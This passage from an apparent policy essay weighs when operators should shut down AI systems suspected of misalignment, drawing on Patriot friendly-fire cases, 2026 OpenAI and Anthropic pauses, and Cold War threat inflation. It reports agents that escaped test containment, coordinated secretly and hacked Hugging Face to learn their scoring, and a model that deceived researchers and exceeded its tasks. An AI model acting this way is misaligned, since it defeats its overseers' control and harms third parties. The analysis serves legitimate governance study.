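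Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a company that signs may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The rule has no exception for what competitors do. A company may save some work by showing that its model is at least as safe as a reference model, but the reference model's own risks must be acceptable, which rules out using a competitor's dangerous model.

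For a suspect system, the EU rule is the closest of these to Anthropic's old promise. But signatories to the Code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a determined company might try to make those criteria depend on what competitors do. The Code also has the backing of a regulator, which none of the companies' own policies have.

OpenAI wrote in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic likewise writes in its policy that the best way to apply its recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. Neither position settles what a company should do with a suspect system before governments act.

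### The dispute over dropping the promise

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, cautiously supported the change. Its researchers conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than maintaining commitments that a company won't follow. They value the Risk Reports, although these still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. They worry most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

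Anthropic's new policy may encourage more honest risk estimates than a strict pause rule. Like any hard limit on risk, a pause rule gives everyone involved a reason to produce a low estimate. The new policy removes some of that pressure because Anthropic can report that a model poses a serious absolute risk and still go ahead. The company has also promised to acknowledge such risks even when its marginal contribution is small. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the danger, but finding a serious risk no longer forces the company to pause.

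A promise to pause can also be worth having even if the company might break it, because breaking it in public is embarrassing and may lead staff to resign or complain to a regulator. A company that has promised only to think hard about pausing can carry on without breaking its promise.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives the most direct defence of not stopping alone. Suppose the careful company has an 80% chance of getting advanced AI right, and anyone else has a 60% chance. If the careful company stops, the world's chance of a good outcome is 60%. If it continues and has an even chance of finishing first, the world's chance is 70%. On these numbers, stopping alone is the worse choice, even for someone who finds a 20% risk of disaster appalling.

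That calculation leaves out the effect of one company's racing on everyone else. If another strong competitor makes all the companies hurry, and this lowers everybody's chance of success by more than 10 points, the careful company should stop after all. The calculation also treats the careful company's 80% as fixed, although its chance of success depends on the particular system it uses. If the company catches its best system deceiving its testers and its chance of success with that system falls below 60%, then by the same reasoning it should stop using the system and let others lead, at least until it has a better one.

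Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy is to make rivals copy good safety practices by competing with them for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that a particular safety practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He admits that being ahead makes the strategy work better but also accelerates the field.

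Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this means Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to win the race on safety, and is pulling others into both races. He considers Anthropic's safety "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks the trade is a bad one. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. He thinks the strategy makes sense only for someone who believes that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

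Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But an operator can be confident that safe AI is possible and still have good reason to think that the system it is running is unsafe. Amodei's condition would not be met in that case, and the system could stay on.

We think Anthropic's change is easier to defend for the general pace of development than for a suspect system. An unconditional promise to stop all development could permanently put a careful company out of the race, and few people would believe it. A promise to take a system offline after strong evidence of deception would set the company back much less, because it could return to an older model and continue its other work. The promise could keep the narrow exception from 2023, for an imminent catastrophe that the AI would help prevent but not for a rival two months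 behind. To use the exception, the company would consult governments and make its reasons public as far as possible.

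## Past decisions to stop, restrict or keep using a suspect system

Few operators have faced a decision like the vote on Agent-4. The closest real cases are an air-defence system that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and several AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic halted, restricted or withheld in 2026. Some of these systems had already done things their operators did not intend, while others were worrying mainly because they were so capable.

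### Patriot and the British Tornado

Patriot is an American system that uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires missiles at the hostile ones. It needs an operator's permission for each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. When the US Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

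Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of the response. There were stories afterwards of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came home very confident in the system. It then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automation in air defence. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 losses later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

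The first loss came on the night of 22 March 2003, when a Patriot battery's radar display showed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, the Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence. The inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification system that every coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way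 from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture. The Army had programmed Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

Patriot misidentified its targets; it was not misaligned in the sense of having its own aims. But its commanders were in a similar position to the operator of a suspect AI system: their system had killed the wrong people, the broken transponder gave the accident a partly innocent explanation, and they thought they needed the system against an enemy. They also had to decide long before anyone could establish the cause, since the British summary came out only in May 2004, 14 months after the accident.

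### The order to bring launchers to ready

The commanders restricted Patriot's operation. They left it in automatic mode and told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could track a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile destroyed it, killing the pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

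The standby rule protected friendly aircraft only while nobody believed an attack was coming. When a threat appeared, the officer made the launchers ready, as the rule allowed. A restriction on a suspect AI system could fail in the same way if operators are allowed to lift it in an emergency. Before relying on such a restriction, an operator should work out what will happen when someone lifts it in a hurry.

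The warning of the missile also came from Patriot itself. The commanders had reason to doubt that the system could correctly identify threats, yet they relied on its identification of one to decide when to let it fire again. OpenBrain would have had the same problem in *AI 2027*, because Agent-4 ran the company's cybersecurity. If Agent-4 had reported a Chinese intrusion and asked for more access to deal with it, the committee would have needed a way to check the report without relying on Agent-4.

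After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved each shot. Approval would often have come too late to intercept a ballistic missile, so Hawley thinks the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". It nearly shut down a system that was protecting troops during a war. Patriot units did not fire again during the invasion, and they had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, which Hawley attributes to luck.

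### Was it wrong to keep Patriot running?

Keeping Patriot on after it shot down the Tornado was probably more defensible than the outcome suggests. Hawley counts 11 missile engagements during the invasion. Two of them hit friendly aircraft, killing three people. Counting only lives, Patriot was worth running if the other nine engagements saved more than three people in total. That seems quite likely, because one missile landing on a crowded base could have killed many more.

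The weakness in this defence is that commanders had options besides using Patriot as it was or not using it at all. They could have loaded the missing identification codes, narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, or taken batteries out of automatic mode when no missile attack was under way. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, commanders barred crews from fully automatic operation after the second loss and told pilots to use the simpler identification system. Both steps seem to have been possible before that loss.

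Hawley thinks Patriot needs a largely automatic mode against a large salvo of missiles, which would overwhelm human operators. But he objects to the idea that a person at the controls is enough to make the system safe. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, the manufacturer, described Patriot as having human override. But the crews had learned to trust the system. A general who summed up their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", and Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes a later Army review that looked into his concern.

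The Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order on 2 April, because it judged that he could still have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. If he is right, blaming the officer also hid the more useful finding that the restriction had depended on one person remembering which mode several other units were in.

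Iraq put up little resistance in the air. The National Interest reports that the US Defense Science Board, an advisory body, was worried because future wars would probably be harder. Against a stronger enemy, more real missiles would have made the protection more valuable, and more friendly aircraft and false tracks would have made mistakes more likely. The benefit and the risk would have risen together, much as d and h do for a more capable AI system.

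### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards, in closed environments that were supposed to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release and calls Internal Model 1. Copies of it that should have been working separately shared their findings through messages on an internal server. In its own investigation in August, METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had communicated, about 700 of which joined the attack.

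The agents were trying to do well on the test. Some of its tasks may have had no solution, and instead of giving up, agents searched other organisations' computers for answers. OpenAI calls this behaviour misaligned, and it was, in the sense that the agents pursued aims their operator did not intend. METR concluded that their main motive was probably to learn how OpenAI would score the test. That is a much smaller aim than taking over the world, but the agents did serious damage in pursuing it, so an operator should not treat over-persistence as harmless.

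Before the break-in, OpenAI had effectively decided to continue. In late May, one of its teams had already noticed an agent using the unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the server, the security team opened an incident, closed one route the agents had used, and later rebuilt the server. The tests then resumed. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

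OpenAI's account of that decision mentions no competitor and no attacker. The people who handled the July incident did not know what the earlier team had seen or how much it mattered, so they dealt with a server fault and carried on. This resembles the scattered knowledge that Vaughan found at NASA. It also shows that a suspect system can stay in use without anyone arguing that it should. A rule about when outside threats justify deferral would not have helped, because nobody was considering a shutdown.

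### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July in response to a security alert. Over the next ten weeks, it halted, restricted or withheld several things for somewhat different reasons.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| After 19 July | Quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1 | Misaligned behaviour |
| After the break-in | Halted research work in which its best models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let it resume case by case | Misaligned behaviour and weak containment |
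| After the break-in, for two weeks | Paused reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Misaligned behaviour and weak containment |
| From 7 August | Paused work on a coming model, Astra, that did not meet new security rules | Dangerous capability |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |
| 3 September | Released Astra without its most advanced cyber functions | Dangerous capability |
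| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra | Misaligned behaviour |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so pausing it does not take any existing model out of use. OpenAI came closest to a shutdown when it quarantined Internal Model 1. That decision was easy because the model had no customers, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone relied on it for protection. In the break-even rule, d was close to zero, so even a small chance of further harm would have justified the quarantine.

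The other measures were more burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of workloads were still on hold a month after the break-in. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

Part of the new monitoring reverses the burden of proof in most arguments for deferral, under which the evidence must be strong enough to justify stopping. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. A half-hour pause in one task causes little disruption, however, and OpenAI has not said that it would apply the same rule to a whole system that its customers depend on.

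Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that the rule could fail if nearly every alert turns out to be harmless. Staff will then get used to clearing alerts, and a 30-minute limit will pressure them to decide quickly, but the rule works only if they are willing to say that they don't know.

### A dangerous model and a misaligned one

OpenAI slowed Astra down because of its abilities; the model took no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing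 down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading company had slowed down because of its own AI's abilities.

By 1 September, OpenAI was confident enough to give Astra the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) separates two ways such a model could do harm. Criminals could use it for attacks, or it could attack something on its own because it was misaligned. The first danger doesn't depend on misalignment, because an obedient Astra would be just as useful as a misaligned one, perhaps more so, to a criminal who got past its safeguards.

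OpenAI's evidence on the second danger was fairly reassuring. The company turned the hardest tasks from the test behind the break-in into traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far.

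A model that scores zero may still cheat occasionally. One that cheats 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without cheating. A model that recognised the trap would also pass, as Agent-4 did with its tests. But the difference between 56% and zero is large, and it would be surprising if it meant nothing.

A better-aligned model can still be riskier if it is more capable. Suppose an operator thinks an old model has a 5% chance of being misaligned and a new one has a 2% chance. If misaligned, the old model would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the new one would have a 20% chance because it is better at hacking. The total risk then doubles, from 0.2% to 0.4%. So OpenAI could believe that Astra was more trustworthy than its predecessor and still think it needed much stronger controls.

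OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restrictions on its cyber functions. *Path to Astra* had promised advanced access first to a small group of testers and then, through the Daybreak Blue programme, to more defenders. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) said the public version would review code and fix flaws but would not write even a demonstration attack. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through this layer of protection, although other safeguards might have caught it.

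Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned its checks might mistakenly slow, pause or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Attackers and defenders, but no competitors

OpenAI cited outside threats in public posts from August and early September. On 7 August it wrote that models like Astra should help defenders find and fix weaknesses "before attackers do". Its 26 August post on the break-in warned that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon be able to do similar things, and that people may use them for deliberate attacks. *Path to Astra* calls helping defenders "a central pillar" of the company's approach to safety.

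Neither these posts nor the 18 August post explaining the pauses cites a competitor as a reason to continue or invokes the competitor clause in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI says it restarted its largest run on 28 August because the new safety and security requirements were in place.

Public posts are limited evidence about motives. A company that wanted to release Astra before a rival's next model would be unlikely to say so in a post about safety, and helping defenders is a more sympathetic reason to give. But the posts show that OpenAI did not think it needed a rival's agreement to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI therefore slowed down while a close competitor was publicly declining to. Axios also noted that neither company was actually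 stopping.

OpenAI seems to have remained among the leading developers despite the pause of a few weeks. In October, Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's general index, though OpenAI might have been ahead without the delay.

The argument about defenders is harder to assess. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, when it admitted its part in the break-in, argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers could use them. This is plausible, but TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the only defender in the story that was under attack, used a Chinese model running on its own computers. At least in that emergency, a defender could manage without Astra. One case doesn't show how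 much better Hugging Face would have done with a stronger model, which is what d measures.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

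The problem this time was the model's behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people about things it had or had not done.

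Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the previous version its most aligned model. An operator therefore cannot assume that a low estimate of p for one version holds for the next, even when the two share a name and much of their training.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to find a line between a model that stays within scope and one that gives up lazily when it "hits friction". She was describing a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and did not mention a rival or an attacker. Training could plausibly produce GPT-6.1's faults. The persistence that makes a model good at long unsupervised tasks, which Gangwar says was supposed to be the main improvement, is similar to the persistence that led Internal Model 1 into Hugging Face.

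This decision is the best evidence in the OpenAI record that a company will give up something valuable because a model seems misaligned. But it was a fairly easy decision to make. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers lost an upgrade rather than a service they relied on. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for a slower pace, so releasing the model would have been embarrassing. The decision also covered only release, so OpenAI could still use the model in-house.

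### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had restricted a model in a similar way five months before Astra. In April 2026, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The outside threat was that attackers would get such abilities, and the programme was meant to give defenders a head start.

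The outside threat played a different role here than it does in the argument for deferral. Anthropic was concerned about what people might do with Mythos Preview, and the threat of attackers was a reason both to keep the model away from most people and to let defenders use it. Glasswing would have been a much stranger plan if Anthropic had suspected the model of misalignment, because it put the model to work on software that many people depend on, and restricting who may use a model does little to stop the model from misusing its own access.

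The value of the head start depends on which abilities had improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but left unclear how much better the model was at finding them. Exploiting flaws is more obviously useful to attackers than to defenders, who mainly need to find and fix them, so this evidence supports the decision to hold the model back. However, developers fixed many Firefox bugs with the model's help, which is evidence that defenders gained something too.

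*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* recounts that members of a Discord group got into Mythos Preview despite the restriction, by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. On 9 June, about two months after the restricted launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By October, the best model that anyone could download scored only five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so defenders needed to use the months in between to prepare.

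### The Pentagon's ban on Mythos

The US defence department has also banned an Anthropic model, Mythos, for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the department affirmed the ban on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had clashed over the terms on which the military could use the company's AI. According to New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, the dispute was about fully automated weapons that could make fatal decisions without human input.

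The ban is some evidence against the claim that no military could safely give up a leading AI model while its adversaries advance. The department was willing to do without one because of a disagreement over conditions, although it may have had good alternatives or underestimated what it was losing. The ban is not evidence of how a government would treat a system it suspected, but an official who later called such a system irreplaceable would have to explain what had changed.

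### How much weight the cases can bear

None of these decisions is a precedent for the hardest case, in which a system is strongly suspected of misalignment, the outside threat is serious, and people depend on the system. Patriot's commanders faced a serious threat and depended on their system, but it had no hidden aims and was not trying to avoid being caught. Internal Model 1 was misaligned, but nobody needed it. Astra and Mythos Preview were dangerous mainly because of their abilities.

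The cases also cannot show that stopping is safe. No external disaster followed any of the pauses, but that would probably be true even if each pause had carried a substantial risk. If five separate shutdowns each raised the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, the figure for d in the base example, there would still be a 90% chance that none of them caused one.

Past cases don't show how often deferral fails. Outsiders hear about a suspect system when it has caused an accident or when a company announces that it has been careful. An operator that ignored a warning sign has little reason to tell anyone if the sign turned out to be a false alarm. The public record therefore probably makes deferral look worse and companies look more cautious than they are.

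A single case can still disprove a general claim. OpenAI's partial pause in the summer shows that a company can slow down for a few weeks even if its rivals don't. The loss of the F/A-18 shows that requiring a person to give the order doesn't guarantee that a system is under control.

The cases also suggest that an operator's decision may depend more on what it can fall back on than on how strongly it suspects the system. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when it had GPT-6 Astra to sell. After the first Patriot loss, in which two men died, commanders kept the system in automatic mode because they had nothing else that could react to a ballistic missile in time. If that pattern holds for AI, operators should prepare for a possible shutdown before anyone suspects the system, by keeping an older one ready to take over.

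## How outside threats are exaggerated to justify racing

An operator's estimate of an outside threat often comes from people who gain if the threat looks large. Threat inflation means presenting an external threat as larger or more certain than the evidence warrants. It can happen without lying, because a few choices, each of which a sincere person might defend, can shift a comparison from favouring shutdown to favouring deferral.

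### From a fair comparison to a pretext

In the base example, d is 2 percentage points. This figure comes from four guesses: a shutdown makes the rival 50 percentage points more likely to catch up, a rival that catches up has a 10% chance of causing the feared harm, the suspect system would prevent half of that harm, and older systems could provide a fifth of that protection. If the external harm is half as bad as an AI catastrophe, the threshold p* is 4.8%, so an operator whose system is 5.7% likely to be misaligned should shut it down.

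Now suppose executives who want to keep the suspect system present only two options, keeping it or having no AI defence. Leaving out the older systems raises d to 2.5 points and p* to 5.9%, which is just enough to reverse the decision.

The executives then use the worst case for the rival and the average case for their own system. They say a rival that caught up might have a 40% chance of causing the harm, which raises p* to 20%. Planning for the worst is reasonable if they do it for both risks. If they also quadrupled their estimate of the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe, from 20% to 80%, p* would fall back to 5.9%.

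Next, they cite the total threat in place of the change that a shutdown would make. They count all 40 points against the shutdown, although the rival might catch up anyway and might do the same harm from behind. The operator could now justify running a system that was as likely as not to be misaligned:

| What the executives do | d | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the risks fairly | 2 points | 4.8% |
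| Leave out the older systems | 2.5 points | 5.9% |
| Also use the worst case for the rival | 10 points | 20% |
| Also count the total threat | 40 points | 50% |

Secrecy then makes the inflated number hard to detect. Governments often have good reason to hide what they know about a rival, because publishing it could reveal how they found out. But a committee member who sees only the final figure cannot tell that somebody changed it from 10% to 40%.

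Finally, the executives assume that the rival will press ahead at the same speed whatever the operator does, so they ignore the possibility that a shutdown would calm the rival or that keeping the system running would provoke it.

### The missile gap

Americans made most of these mistakes about Soviet nuclear missiles between 1957 and 1961. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, many people in the United States believed that it was also pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach American cities. They called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap". Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official, reviewed the affair in a secret 1968 study, now in a declassified file from the CIA (1970). The estimates came down like this:

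| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Period it covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers probable | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

Even the last estimate was somewhat high. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says the Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, says there were only four in all. The United States had its first working ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and had at least as many deployed as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed gap.

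The Arms Control Association explains that the error arose partly because analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* deploy, and the public compared that figure with the number the United States planned to build. The Defense Department began giving Congress estimates of the number the Soviet Union would probably deploy only in January 1960.

The analysts also had very little evidence of deployment. They knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but could not watch most of the places where the missiles might be. They reasoned, logically, that a lack of firm evidence did not prove that no missiles were deployed, but this meant that finding none could hardly ever lower their estimate. According to Day, Air Force analysts argued that large numbers of missiles could be in areas that spy planes had not photographed.

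In a draft briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, a senior intelligence official, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers, but did so because the threat was too important to leave out. An operator estimating d is in a similar position, and Kent's candour is worth copying, although his note stayed unpublished.

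The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. A rival's own claims are therefore poor evidence of what it can do, particularly if it wants to impress investors or enemies.

### Who gained from the error

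Fear of a missile gap with the Soviet Union gave the Air Force a case for more missiles and the Democrats an argument against a Republican government in the 1960 election. The Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles were consistently higher than those of the other services. Preble (2004) argues in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* that Kennedy owed his victory largely to this fear, and that his government kept the myth going to justify a military build-up. Within months of taking office, Kennedy got Congress to raise the defence budget by more than 15%.

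It is harder to show that Kennedy knew the claim was false. The head of the CIA briefed him for about two hours in July 1960, including on Soviet missiles. But the official estimate still projected 140–200 launchers for mid-1961, so a briefing that followed it could have left Kennedy quite alarmed. Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while so much Soviet territory remained unseen. The Arms Control Association also says it is difficult to be sure of anyone's motives.

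Secrecy helped the public go on believing in a missile gap. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* recounts that the Eisenhower government had spy-plane photographs that undercut the claim, but could not publish them without revealing its spying. Kennedy's opponent, Richard Nixon, refused to use the secret evidence to defend himself. The Park Service probably overstates how much the photographs proved, since the government's own analysts were still badly wrong. Even so, officials were withholding evidence against a threat, whereas people usually worry that officials will hide how weak the evidence for one is.

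### How the estimate came down

New evidence brought a sudden correction in 1961. Satellites had begun photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by the following summer analysts had positively identified ICBM sites for the first time. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) reproduces the resulting estimate, including the drop to 10–25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the number at about 50. According to Day, a satellite mission in late 1961 finally showed that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not filled with missiles.

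Ordinary review did not stop the agencies from overestimating the 1961 force at least fivefold, because everyone was reasoning from the same thin evidence. The CIA had consulted 40 outside missile advisers in 1958–59, the agencies had shared their evidence, and any agency could record a dissent. If an AI operator made a tenfold error and used a d of 20 points when the true value was 2, p* would be 33% instead of 4.8%.

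The Soviet threat was real in other ways. The 1961 estimate also included about 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, and that figure held up. The ICBM force also grew later. State Department records give an estimate of 205–235 launchers for mid-1964, and a declassified document on The Black Vault, a website that collects government files, gives 1,527 for October 1972. It would therefore also have been wrong to conclude in 1961 that Soviet ICBMs would never matter.

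An error about a rival's AI could last longer than one about its planes or missiles, because satellites can't show how capable an unreleased model is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is also much harder to count, and that the tests used to measure it are often inaccurate.

### How a defensive measure looks to the other side

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of why the rival's behaviour is not fixed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A country that builds missiles may know it means only to deter an attack, but its neighbour sees the missiles and builds its own, which appears to confirm the first country's fear. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could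 tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

AI used for cybersecurity seems to fit that description fairly well. An operator may run a suspect system to find flaws in its own country's software, but the same system could find flaws in anyone's. A rival that sees the operator keep it running despite signs of misalignment could reasonably conclude that the operator is preparing an attack or is in too much of a hurry to be careful.

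*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, but that American policy could provoke it to start. An American official who cited a race with China to justify keeping a suspect system running might therefore help to create that race.

The missile gap may have had an effect of this kind. According to an essay on History News Network, the historian John Lewis Gaddis has suggested that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the superpowers nearly went to war, may have resulted partly from Kennedy's posturing during and after the election. This is one historian's interpretation of an event with several causes, but it is a reason not to assume that tough talk is harmless.

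Jervis's argument does not always favour restraint. Some states do want to expand, and they may read a concession as weakness. An operator has to judge which kind of rival it faces, and it can easily get this wrong in either direction.

### Is the race itself a fiction?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual one. They worried that competition could reward companies and governments for cutting corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitions for world leadership in AI. They asked what AI researchers could do about the danger and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

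Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of an American–Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost entirely in the West. The existing race to build human-level AI is mainly between American companies. He adds that many prominent people who promote the story stand to gain from it through investment or looser rules.

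Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives some of the evidence against the claim that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, does not mention AGI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as it would probably have to for a serious national attempt. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, which is a weaker commitment than racing to build it.

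Some evidence suggests that China does want to lead in advanced AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies, and that a Chinese computer scientist described AI in the *People's Daily* as a commanding height in great-power competition. The paper also warns that Beijing's internal debates are opaque, so outsiders have to infer its aims from speeches and rules. A public plan that leaves out AGI is weak evidence about what a government would do in secret.

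The argument about fiction applies more to some outside threats than to others. If China is mostly trying to use AI in its factories and hospitals, the fear that it will build a superintelligence to conquer the world looks inflated. But a company that only wants to sell a good product can still release a model that criminals download, and the leading Chinese models are a few months behind the American ones, regardless of what their makers intend.

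China's aims do affect how it would respond to an American shutdown, though. It would probably take advantage of one if it is trying to win, but it would have less reason to hurry if it is mainly following.

### How companies and officials have used China

Abiri collects the advice that American AI companies sent the government in March 2025 for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state-level rules could weaken the economy and undermine national security. Google said policy would determine the outcome of a global competition, and asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked officials to find and remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but also wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

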